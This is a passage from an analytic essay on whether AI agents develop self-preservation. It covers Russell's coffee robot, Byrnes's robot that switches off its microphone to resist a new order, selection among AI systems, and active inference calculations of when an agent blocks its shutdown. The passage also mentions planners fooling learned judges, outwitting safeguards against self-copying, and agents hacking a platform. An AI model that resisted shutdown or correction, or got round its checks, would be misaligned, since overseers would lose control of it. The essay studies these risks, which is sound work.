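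LeCun compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes, which would be deadly but nobody would be stupid enough to build. He also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. This doesn't follow for a machine that plans, though it may be true of animals. If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and being switched off would prevent that, it has as much reason to avoid being switched off as to fetch the coffee.

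The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share human values. Russell answered that people did so all the time, for example by making social media systems that maximised clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system and had to replace it. LeCun thought it was unremarkable, because people had noticed a bad side effect and corrected it. Both descriptions are accurate. They disagreed about whether people would always be able to make such corrections.

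By then the disagreement was much narrower. Zador accepted that value alignment, or giving machines goals that match human values, was important and unsolved. LeCun accepted that designing good objectives was hard. He ended by saying he thought they might all agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity.

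Nobody in the exchange had refuted Russell's claim that a goal can give a machine a reason to survive. LeCun had more or less granted it in his first reply, when he said that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, which implies that the robot had it until then. The dispute had moved to whether designers can reliably offset that reason.

LeCun's list relies on people being able to change a machine's objective. He expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can do this directly. But an agent generally has a reason to protect its present goal. When Bengio worried that very capable systems might foil attempts to change their objectives, LeCun suggested building equally capable systems to set the objectives, which he compared to the part of some AI systems that learns to judge what another part produces. Bengio replied that such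 learned judges tend to be biased, and that optimising against a fixed one doesn't work.

### How a planner comes to resist a new order

Byrnes largely accepts Hawkins's account of the neocortex and agrees that motives are separate from intelligence. But a model of the world doesn't act by itself, and Hawkins wants intelligent machines to do useful work, such as building on Mars. Such machines therefore need a component that does what the older brain areas do. In Byrnes's reply to Hawkins, a learning system proposes plans and a simpler system scores them.

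Suppose the judge gives high scores only to plans that end with the robot delivering coffee. A person is walking over to tell the robot to fetch tea instead. Byrnes follows what happens inside the machine:

1. The learning system predicts that the robot will hear the new order, will then want only to fetch tea, and will never deliver the coffee.
2. The judge gives this course of events a low score, because nobody has reprogrammed it yet and it still scores plans by whether coffee arrives.
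3. The learning system searches for alternatives. It finds that if the robot switches off its microphone, it won't hear the order and will deliver the coffee.
4. The judge gives this plan a high score, and the robot switches off its microphone.

Hawkins thought designers would have to go out of their way to build a machine that accepted a first request and ignored the next. This robot's designers built in neither that behavior nor a survival drive. The robot resists the new order because it predicts the order's effects and scores them by the old goal, and it would avoid its off switch for the same reason.

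Byrnes agrees that designers should aim for something like a judge that scores plans by whether the robot is doing what people currently want, which would give switching off the microphone a low score. But he doubts that they know how to build one. If the judge understood the world as well as the learning system does, it would be an intelligent machine that needed motives of its own, and designers would face the same problem again. A simple judge would have no direct way of telling what people want.

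A simple judge also has to score plans involving things it can't represent. A robot building a Mars colony might need a lubricant for a gear in an oxygen machine, but the judge has no representation of lubricants. It can only learn, step by step, to give high scores to patterns in the learning system that lead to patterns it already scores highly. Byrnes believes human brains do something similar.

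This can go wrong in two ways. The rule that designers write for the judge may only roughly match what they want, which AI researchers call outer misalignment. The judge's learned associations may also depart from that rule, which is a form of inner misalignment. Byrnes finds an example of inner misalignment in *A Thousand Brains*, where Hawkins approvingly explains how the neocortex can override the old brain. If human intelligence can escape the control of the parts of the brain that steer it, artificial intelligence might do the same.

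Hawkins also expects machines to have safety features, like the automatic brakes on a car. Byrnes considers a module that stops a robot from copying its own code. This could work well while the robot is unsophisticated. But a robot that is much cleverer than the module and has a reason to copy itself would look for ways around it, so the safeguard is secure only if the robot also wants it to work.

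Byrnes assumes that the judge must be simple, but a large neural network might learn to recognise what people would approve of without having any goals of its own. Byrnes responds to this in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, from July 2026. When researchers search for the image that an image classifier scores most highly, they get bizarre pictures that the classifier misreads. Byrnes expects a capable planner to find plans that fool a learned judge in the same way. This is less likely if the planner searches narrowly, for example by comparing a few ordinary ways to fetch coffee rather than millions of possible plans.

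### LeCun and Byrnes on objective-driven AI

LeCun wants to build machines quite similar to the one that worries Byrnes. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes a system with a world model that predicts the result of each possible action. Someone specifies a target state, and the system searches for a series of actions that will reach it.

LeCun calls this approach objective-driven AI. In a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he writes that designers should make AI systems unable to do anything except fulfil the goals people give them, within safety guardrails. He considers large language models intrinsically unsafe because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that in 2025 he expected objective-driven systems to be safe by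 construction, and compared this to the careful engineering that makes aircraft safe.

His case for safety therefore depends heavily on engineers writing the right guardrails, because if the design works as he intends, the machine will obey whatever guardrails they write.

Byrnes takes almost the opposite view of these two kinds of system. In the July 2026 FAQ, he argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and planning by search both tend to produce ruthless agents, because both are built to maximise a score. In one experiment, a student used an evolutionary algorithm to create a program that played a form of noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The program learned to win by default by placing its moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Byrnes expects a more capable planner to treat human interference as another thing to prepare for, as a person takes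 an umbrella in case of rain. He considers today's language models mostly exempt, because most of their behaviour comes from imitating people.

This is consistent with Byrnes's other recent writing. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), he expected a paradigm shift towards more brain-like AI and thought that aligning it would be hard. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he expected superintelligent AI to be ruthless by default unless someone invented new techniques to prevent it. But in the July FAQ he writes that a solution probably exists, because human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet people aren't ruthless all the time.

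The human example also changes what follows from Zador and LeCun's argument, because evolution gave people compassion as well as hunger and fear. Byrnes agrees that evolution supplied people's innate drives and that programmers will have to supply a machine's. But a machine that did not go through natural selection would lack compassion too, unless someone worked out how to build it in. Whether that makes it dangerous depends on whether planners are ruthless by default. Much of Byrnes's evidence comes from games and simulations, where only the score mattered and the program had no opportunity to care about people. This evidence shows that planners exploit badly written goals, but it is weaker evidence about planners that have learned a lot about human values.

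In 2019, LeCun could still object that essentially no AI system was autonomous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun says in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents in such incidents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, the agents needed no survival instinct or desire for power to cause trouble. That supports his account of where such drives come from but gives little reassurance about the behaviour, because Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its owner asked.

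### Selection among AI systems

Machines might eventually undergo natural selection too. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems would amount to natural selection and favour selfish systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reject most of this argument but accept that it could hold under certain conditions.

Hendrycks applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must tend to inherit the traits responsible. AI systems can meet all three. They differ from one another, developers copy and build on some and abandon others, and new systems keep features of the old. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever systems best help them beat their rivals, and expects those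 systems to be deceptive and power-seeking.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions but has produced many meek and obedient breeds. A dog that attacks people is unlikely to have puppies, because its owners kill it or prevent it from breeding. The outcome therefore depends on whether the selection is blind. A trait spreads in the wild if it helps its bearers to survive and reproduce, whereas under domestication it spreads if the breeder wants it. At present people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich think AI systems resemble domestic animals more than wild ones. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems in large leaps, which makes the process even less like evolution in the wild.

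Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems that are lethal. Breeders also get results they didn't choose, such as poisonous new varieties of potato. Competition might make developers careless, although Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial pressure. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its inner workings are harder to understand.

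People can also select for a trait without noticing. Suppose offices renew contracts only for the robots that deliver the most letters. If some robots dodge the caretaker and finish their rounds, they will deliver more than those that stop when told to, so dodging will spread even though no office wanted it. To prevent this, someone has to notice the dodging and count it against the robot.

A robot that understood how people were selecting it might hide its dodging. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent which hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfish machines, but a robot with no selfish drive might also hide its dodging so that it can deliver the letters. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, because they leave instrumental convergence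 outside their argument.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could acquire a survival drive that no designer had given them if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human control. If the copies varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection would probably favour those that preserved themselves and resisted being switched off. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think that sufficiently intelligent systems might design their own successors instead of leaving the outcome to blind selection. The successors' drives would then depend on the earlier systems' goals.

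## Whether the free energy principle makes survival a goal of every agent

Zador and LeCun expect survival drives only in products of evolution. The free energy principle seems to offer another source, because it applies to anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, however it came about. That appears to include a running AI agent. If the principle made survival a goal of everything it applies to, a machine could have that goal without evolving it or arriving at it by reasoning.

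The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed the principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to physical systems in general. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) phrases the principle's starting question as "if things exist, what must they do?" Many theories in biology start from the opposite question of what things must do in order to exist.

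### Surprise and its upper bound

The surprise of a state is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln p. A state with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. Surprise in this sense measures how unusual a state is and does not require anyone to feel surprised.

Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise:

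F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

Here s is what the system observes, and η is the hidden states of the world outside it. The probabilities p come from a generative model. The system's current belief about the hidden states is q(η), and p(η | s) is the belief it should have after observing s, according to Bayes's rule. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(η) is from p(η | s). The last term is the surprise of the observation. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when q(η) matches p(η | s).

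Suppose the office robot's model gives the caretaker a 0.2 chance of being in the corridor. It gives footsteps a probability of 0.9 if the caretaker is there and 0.1 otherwise. Footsteps then have an overall probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35. If the robot hears footsteps and doesn't change its belief, its free energy is 1.86. If it uses Bayes's rule to raise its estimate that the caretaker is there to 0.69, its free energy falls to 1.35.

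No change of belief can reduce the robot's free energy further. The robot can only lower it by changing what it hears, for example by moving out of earshot, because silence has a surprise of 0.30. This apparent tendency to avoid the caretaker depends entirely on the probabilities in the robot's model. If footsteps had a probability of 0.95, silence would have a surprise of 3.00, and the robot would reduce its free energy by going to find the caretaker.

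### The boundary around a thing

The principle also requires a way to separate a system from everything else. For this Friston uses a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states b that makes the internal states μ and the external states η statistically independent of each other:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

In other words, someone who already knows the state of the boundary learns nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In Friston and colleagues' example of a cell, the surface is sensory and the protein filaments just beneath it are active. In the office robot, the camera and microphone would be sensory and the motors active.

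In the standard version, Friston and colleagues define a thing as something that has such a boundary and tends to return to a set of characteristic states. It therefore tends to move from improbable states towards probable ones, which reduces surprise. Each state of the boundary also corresponds to a most likely internal state and to a probability distribution over what is outside. Friston and colleagues define this distribution as the belief that the internal state encodes. The belief is then correct by definition, so D is zero and free energy equals surprise. One can therefore describe the internal and active states as minimising free energy.

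### From persisting to striving

The free energy principle's vocabulary can make it seem that an AI agent strives to survive, because the agent persists and things that persist minimise free energy. The publisher's summary of *A Drive to Survive*, a critical book by Kathryn Nave, describes the principle's central move as formalising the drive for self-preservation. On this account, a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive.

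The free energy principle assumes that a thing persists and derives what follows from that. It doesn't show that the thing will keep persisting, or that it does anything in order to persist. If a caretaker switches a robot off for good, the robot no longer meets the principle's definition of a thing that persists, but the principle remains true.

Staying on also need not be the most likely pattern. Suppose the robot runs for 8 hours a day and is off for 16. Over a month, being off has a surprise of 0.41 and being on has a surprise of 1.10. If minimising surprise meant striving, this robot would strive to be off. Taking the time of day into account still doesn't show that the robot strives to stay on, because it is typically off at night. One could instead count the robot as a thing only while it runs, but then the description leaves out what happens at the end of the working day.

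A stone persists far longer than any robot, but it doesn't strive to. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes active things from inert ones, which have no active states, and says that nobody could observe whether an inert thing minimises free energy. A stone is probably close to inert. If the free energy principle covers stones anyway, minimising free energy can't amount to striving. If it doesn't, persistence alone isn't enough to bring something under the principle, and inferring that AI agents strive to survive requires a further premise about what kind of thing an AI agent is.

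A thermostat does act on its surroundings. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) analyses a similar device, the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two balls on a spinning shaft swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The paper describes the governor with a generative model in which it "expects" the arms holding the balls to return to a fixed angle. The difference between the actual and expected angle is a prediction error, and moving the valve reduces it. With a few simplifying assumptions, this model gives the usual equation for the engine near its steady speed.

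The governor contains no such model, so the model exists only for the observer. Baltieri and colleagues add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. Even if the governor had the goal this description gives it, that goal would be a steady angle. The governor would do nothing to stop an engineer from unscrewing it, just as a thermostat does nothing to stop someone from pulling it off the wall.

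It is also unclear what counts as survival for a program that can be restored from backup. Suppose a company stops a program on Friday, keeps a copy of its memory, and restarts it on another computer on Monday. If the thing is the running process, it ended on Friday, when no activity remained for a boundary to separate from the rest of the world. If the thing is the stored pattern, it lasted all weekend without doing anything, because the company kept the disk safe. An agent striving to preserve the process would resist being stopped on Friday, while one striving to preserve the pattern might only want a reliable backup. The definition of a thing can't determine which of these the agent would care about, and a program's makers might give it no preference about either.

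### Free energy in chemical spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested parts of this framework on a simulated system that looks alive but behaves entirely according to two short equations. Two chemicals react and spread across a surface, forming lasting spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die.

Pearson first asked whether the edge of a spot acts as a Markov blanket. He used 96,315 observations of spots to measure the statistical dependence between the concentrations inside and just outside a spot, before and after controlling for the chemical flow across the edge. If the edge were a Markov blanket, controlling for the flow would reduce this dependence to zero, but it rose by 73%. Pearson attributes the rise to the fact that the flow depends on the difference between the two concentrations. Fixing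 the flow therefore fixes that difference, which makes the outside concentration easier to predict from the inside one.

Using the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow reduced the dependence by only about a fifth. Using a band of surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius removed nearly all of it, but a somewhat thinner band did the same around areas with no spot. This kind of boundary therefore results from short-range chemistry and doesn't single out anything resembling an organism.

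Pearson also fitted a generative model to the spots and calculated their free energy. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might expect of a creature with a life cycle. But the equations that drive the simulation contain no beliefs or goals. Someone could calculate a similar curve for an AI agent, and it would be no better evidence that the agent wanted to survive.

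The blanket test is weaker as evidence against the principle itself. Pearson tested the states of the spots at single moments, and notes that a blanket may depend more on their history. Friston and others had already moved towards describing whole paths through time, which doesn't require a steady pattern of states. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that this approach answers several earlier objections, including ones based on flames and organisms, whose boundaries move. But a flame can have a well-defined moving boundary without wanting to keep burning, so finding such a boundary doesn't show that a system has a motive to survive.

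### What "as if" means

Friston doesn't claim that everything that persists has a motive. In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues ask whether minimising free energy explains what happens inside a thing or merely describes it. They answer that an outside observer can't see the internal states directly and so can say only that it "looks as if" those states are inferring what is outside.

This claim is about how to interpret the description, not whether it is accurate. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston compares the description to one of the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. That description is exact for calculating the moon's orbit, but anyone landing there would need to know about the craters. Friston argues that inference can likewise be an exact description of a brain's activity at a suitable scale. He calls this a mathematical equivalence that is open to several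 interpretations.

Critics say the principle's supporters confuse the map with the territory, mistaking a scientist's model of a system for something inside the system. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy*, reply that the principle is a map of the parts of the world that behave as if they were maps themselves. They present it as a general method for modelling physical things, especially self-organising systems. A scientist can use it to model a system without assuming that the system literally makes inferences. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) restates this defence but accepts that someone could still mistake parts of the model for parts of the system.

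Someone who infers that the robot strives to persist because it does persist makes this mistake. They take a probability distribution that a scientist uses to describe the robot's usual behaviour and treat it as something the robot is trying to bring about. The defence therefore protects the principle but makes it useless as evidence for a survival goal. To find out whether the robot has such a goal, one has to examine its code or what it has learned.

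### Byrnes's objections and Leventov's replies

Byrnes accepts that the human cortex predicts sensory input and learns from its errors, which he regards as a real hypothesis that could have been false. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain and everything else. Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, answered most of his points in March 2023 in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*.

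Byrnes first objects that the principle is a tautology, so anything that follows from it also follows directly from its premises. Supporters largely agree. Friston and colleagues call it almost tautological, and Ramstead and colleagues say their approach gives mathematical form to the truism that systems typically do whatever they typically do. Byrnes accepts that a tautology can be useful, and gives the example of Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries and which physicists would struggle to do without. But he has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

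Leventov replies that scientists use principles of this kind to build specific theories, which they can then test. To show that the principle is useful, Leventov cites DishBrain, an experiment that connected a culture of neurons to a simulated game of Pong and reported apparent learning within five minutes. Leventov argues that this is hard to make sense of without active inference. But the example is weak. A reader pointed out in the comments that the cultures seemed to hit the ball only about once per rally, and Leventov admitted to only skimming the paper. Leventov also accepted that one could equally describe the neurons as using a form of reinforcement learning.

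The general point about principles and theories is sound, and Friston and colleagues make it more clearly. They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which helps to calculate a ball's path once the details are known but gives no instructions for throwing it. They say that committing to a specific generative model means committing to a theory that could turn out false. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some critics doubt this because they think the predictions of active inference differ too little from those of other theories to count as falsifiable.

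Byrnes also suggests checking any claim that the principle makes organisms do something by looking for a simple system that meets the principle's premises but doesn't do that thing. He takes the premises to be roughly that a thing regulates itself and keeps its body intact. A thermostat in a sturdy case seems to meet these premises but never resists being unplugged, which would make it a counterexample to the claim that everything covered by the principle defends its own existence.

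His second objection is that the principle applies equally to bacteria and human brains, so it is an unlikely starting point for explaining curiosity or self-reflection. Leventov considers this generality an advantage, particularly for AI safety, because nobody knows how the first generally intelligent AI systems will work. A framework that covers every design could provide a common vocabulary for discussing them.

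A common vocabulary is useful, but to predict whether a robot will dodge the caretaker, we need to know how robots that dodge differ from robots that don't. *Path integrals* does distinguish between kinds of things, including "strange" things, which learn about their own actions only through their senses. We can therefore describe them as inferring what they are doing, and Friston and colleagues think this may suit the behaviour of sentient agents. The office robot might be strange if it tracked its own movements with its camera. That would make it a better candidate for an agent, but it would not tell us whether the robot preferred to stay on.

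Byrnes also objects to how the word "prediction" is used. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather predicts explicitly, by producing a signal now that is meant to match a later one. A thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it keeps the temperature constant. Byrnes thinks using one word for both obscures what is special about the cortex, which can build complex models and use them to plan.

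Leventov objects that Byrnes doesn't define the two kinds of prediction and ignores a large philosophical literature on whether minds need internal representations, but Byrnes's examples make the difference clear enough, and some of the technical literature draws a similar one. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish being a model from having one. An observer can treat a Watt governor as a model of its engine, while a brain that predicts its sensory inputs is better described as having a model. They consider this a matter of degree, and suggest that it is reasonable to say a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions.

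This matters for power-seeking because an agent needs a model to work out that being switched off would leave its task unfinished. A robot that only behaves as if it expected to be on can't reason that way, however low its free energy.

Leventov also concedes that the principle "in itself, is not a theory of agency", which supports Byrnes. Leventov's reason is that the path-based form of the principle concerns what a system's internal states encode about the world over the same period, not what the system wants to happen later. Active inference is a theory of agency because it adds preferences about the future and a rule for choosing actions based on them. Leventov accepts that much of the literature glosses over this step, and tentatively prefers to see active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it.

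In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. He thinks this is incompatible with the foundations of active inference. Leventov's reply predates this point, but his explanations in the comments suggest an answer. In active inference, "belief" means a probability distribution, and a goal is a distribution over future observations. An agent can have one distribution for what it prefers and another for what it predicts will happen under a given plan. The office robot could assign a 95% probability to the caretaker switching it off at six and still strongly prefer to deliver the last nine letters.

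That answer works for the algorithm but not for the principle alone. Friston and colleagues define the cost of an observation as how surprising it is for that kind of thing, so a thing "prefers" whatever usually happens to it. A robot that a caretaker switches off every evening would then "prefer" to be off in the evening, even if its code contained no such preference. Byrnes is right that this isn't what people normally mean by wanting.

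### What would turn the principle into a prediction

On its own, the free energy principle doesn't predict whether an artificial agent will try to survive. It fits both a robot that hides from the caretaker and one that doesn't, as long as each behaves in its characteristic way. It therefore gives no reason to expect a survival goal in every AI agent or to rule one out in any particular agent.

To get a prediction from the free energy principle, someone has to specify what counts as the agent, which outcomes it prefers, and what it can foresee about being switched off.

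## What active inference agents do when they can be switched off

A programmer has to specify an active inference agent's preferences and its model of the world, so one can calculate whether the agent will let someone switch it off.

### How the agent scores a plan

An active inference agent gives each plan a score, its expected free energy G, and favours plans with low scores:

G(plan) = D[Q(o | plan) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

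Here o is a future observation, and s is the hidden state of the world that produces it. Q(o | plan) is the probability the agent gives to each observation if it follows the plan. P(o) is the agent's preference, also expressed as a probability distribution. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the prediction is from the preference. Researchers call this divergence risk.

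The other term is ambiguity. P(o | s) is the probability of each observation in a given state, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when one observation is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. E averages the entropy over the states the agent expects to reach.

Suppose the office robot gives the lift a 50% chance of working. One display is always correct, while another is broken and shows "working" or "out of order" at random. The robot expects either display to show each message half the time. If it has no preference between the messages, the risk is zero for both displays. The ambiguity is zero for the accurate display and 0.69 for the broken one, so the robot consults the accurate one.

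When a plan has several steps, the agent adds up the scores of its steps to get the plan's total score, G. It gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G). For each possible next action, it adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with that action, then takes the action with the highest total. Some versions instead pick an action at random, using these totals as the probabilities.

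In an artificial agent, the preferences usually come from the designer. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, so someone has to specify their preferences, P(o), in advance. They regard this as equivalent to designing a reward function. Programmers often take the reward from an existing test environment and make it the preferred observation.

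In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, however, Kiefer (2025) notes that in some formulations the agent uses a single model both to predict the world and to define its preferences. A robot of that kind that had run continuously for years might come to "prefer" being on.

An active inference algorithm needs some distribution over the observations an agent prefers, P(o), but those preferences need not include survival. An office robot's P(o) can be entirely about letters. Some descriptions of active inference nonetheless make survival sound like part of the algorithm. For example, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) states that biological and artificial agents must keep their sensations within a hospitable range to survive.

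### A robot that can block its own shutdown

Suppose the robot observes only whether it finishes its round. If it allows the caretaker to switch it off, it has a 0.60 chance of finishing. If it blocks the switch, the chance is 0.95. The robot can always tell whether it has finished, so ambiguity is zero and G is just the risk. If the designer has set the preferred probability of finishing at 0.9, the scores are:

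G(allow) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.9) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.1) ≈ 0.31

G(block) = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.02

The robot leans towards blocking shutdown because blocking has the lower score. With a preference of 0.6, allowing shutdown scores 0 and blocking it scores 0.33, so the robot leans towards allowing it.

| Preferred probability of finishing | G if it allows shutdown | G if it blocks | Probability it gives to blocking |
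|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.04 | 76% |

A robot that always takes the most probable action switches from allowing to blocking when the preference passes about 0.795.

All four robots prefer finishing to not finishing, and all predict that blocking would make finishing more likely. An agent that maximised its chance of finishing would block in every row. The robot with a preference of 0.6 doesn't, because it is trying to match a distribution in which the chance of finishing is 0.6, so 0.95 is too high. Few people want things in this way; someone who would like to catch a train and thinks a 0.6 chance is fair doesn't object to a 0.95 chance.

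Splitting the risk in two shows where the difference comes from:

D[Q(o | plan) ‖ P(o)] = −E[ln P(o)] − H(Q(o | plan))

The first part measures how far the plan's likely outcomes fall short of the preferred ones. For the robot with a preference of 0.6, this shortfall is 0.67 for allowing and 0.53 for blocking, so on this part alone the robot would block. The second part is a credit for an uncertain outcome, which is 0.67 for allowing and 0.20 for blocking. With both parts counted, the robot allows.

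This is a poor basis for safety. If the caretaker switched the robot off so often that allowing the switch-off left only a 0.1 chance of finishing, the score for allowing it would rise to 0.55. The robot would then block the switch-off, even though its preference was still 0.6.

Giving the robot a preference about the shutdown itself is more reliable. Suppose the robot also observes whether it obeyed the caretaker, and the designer sets the preferred probability of having obeyed at 0.95, whether or not the robot finishes. This adds 0.05 to the score for allowing shutdown and 3.00 to the score for blocking it. Even with a preference of 0.9 for finishing, the totals are 0.36 for allowing and 3.01 for blocking, so the robot strongly favours allowing shutdown. The preference works like the penalty for the coffee robot and has the same weakness, because the robot has to recognise slipping down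 a side corridor as disobedience.

A designer could also create an aversion to shutdown by accident. Suppose "switched off" is one of the robot's possible observations, and a designer who is thinking only about letters gives it a preferred probability, P(o), of one in a thousand. Any plan that is certain to end with the robot off then has a risk of 6.9. If the designer enters zero, the risk is infinite, and the robot will prefer any plan that rules out shutdown completely. To make the robot indifferent to being off, the designer has to make that observation as probable as the alternatives or omit it from the possible observations, as in the original calculation.

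Leventov's *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* equates instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. The robot with a preference of 0.6 in the table is a counterexample, because it minimises expected free energy by letting the caretaker switch it off. A weaker, more defensible claim is that an agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it strongly prefers outcomes that require its continued work and nothing in its preferences counts against resisting.

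Leventov also points out that active inference doesn't fix how far ahead an agent plans, and that an AI system could plan indefinitely far ahead. The planning horizon matters because a plan's score accumulates over time. Suppose a robot prefers to deliver a letter in each hour with probability 0.9, and expects to do so if it is on. Every hour off then adds 2.3 to a plan's score. A robot that looks one hour ahead has a modest reason to avoid being off, but one that looks ahead over a 16-hour night has a reason 16 times as large.

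### When matching becomes maximising

An active inference agent can behave exactly like a reward maximiser. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when this happens. They convert a reward R into a preference:

P(s) is proportional to exp(β × R(s))

The number β sets how strongly the agent is motivated to reach high-reward states. If finishing the round has a reward of 1 and not finishing has a reward of 0, a preference of 0.6 corresponds to a β of 0.41, and a preference of 0.9 to a β of 2.20. The robots in the table therefore all have the same reward function and differ only in β. The advantage of blocking for any of them is:

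G(allow) − G(block) = 0.35β − 0.47

The 0.35 is the extra chance of finishing, and the 0.47 is the credit for uncertainty that the robot loses by blocking. As β increases, the credit for uncertainty matters less. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. The robot then blocks whenever blocking improves its chance of finishing, like Russell's coffee robot. Raising the stakes has the same effect as raising β, because the two are multiplied together, so a robot that accepts shutdown during a minor errand might resist it during an important one.

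The proof applies only to an agent that knows how its actions change the world and plans over a finite number of steps. If the agent can't see the state of the world directly, it must infer that state exactly, which real systems generally can't do.

The planning method also matters. Standard active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent looks one step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose the robot can leave a parcel at the front desk, which works 70% of the time, or go to a corridor with two doors. One of the doors will be unlocked, and the robot will see which one when it arrives. "Corridor, then left door" and "corridor, then right door" each work half the time, so the standard method sends the robot to the front desk. A newer method called sophisticated inference works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well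 at each later point, given what it then sees. With this method, the robot goes to the corridor, looks at the doors and always delivers the parcel. Da Costa and colleagues prove that sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

Much of the formal case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown depends on the value of later choices. An agent that plans with fixed sequences can underestimate that value, whereas sophisticated inference takes it into account. The results about power should therefore largely apply to active inference agents that use sophisticated inference and have very strong preferences. They don't apply perfectly, because the theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns an unlimited future. The objection that designers don't choose goals at random also applies here, since they don't choose P(o) at random either.

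### The dark room

Critics of the free energy principle have long asked why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this "dark-room problem" in a dialogue between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. If the critics are right, an active inference agent should prefer to be switched off, because nothing unexpected can happen to it then.

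Friston, the physicist in the dialogue, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal that expects a rich and changing environment would find a dark room very surprising and leave as soon as it could. Some animals live in caves because evolution has fitted them to expect the dark. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection, and a review of the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives much the same answer as Friston.

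The reply succeeds, but it leaves the theory without a general prediction. Clark, the philosopher in the dialogue, worries that the theory is too accommodating because it fits both animals that seek out the dark and animals that avoid it. Some defenders say that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that seeks out the dark would be "optimistic" in the same sense, because it too expects to end up in its characteristic state. The designer's choice of P(o) therefore determines whether a robot seeks or avoids the off state.

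### Curiosity as a reason to stay on

Another reply to the dark-room problem doesn't depend on what the agent prefers. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent has to learn about the world in order to keep prediction error low in the long run. It will therefore leave the dark room to explore, even if its errors increase for a while. One can see this by rearranging the formula for G:

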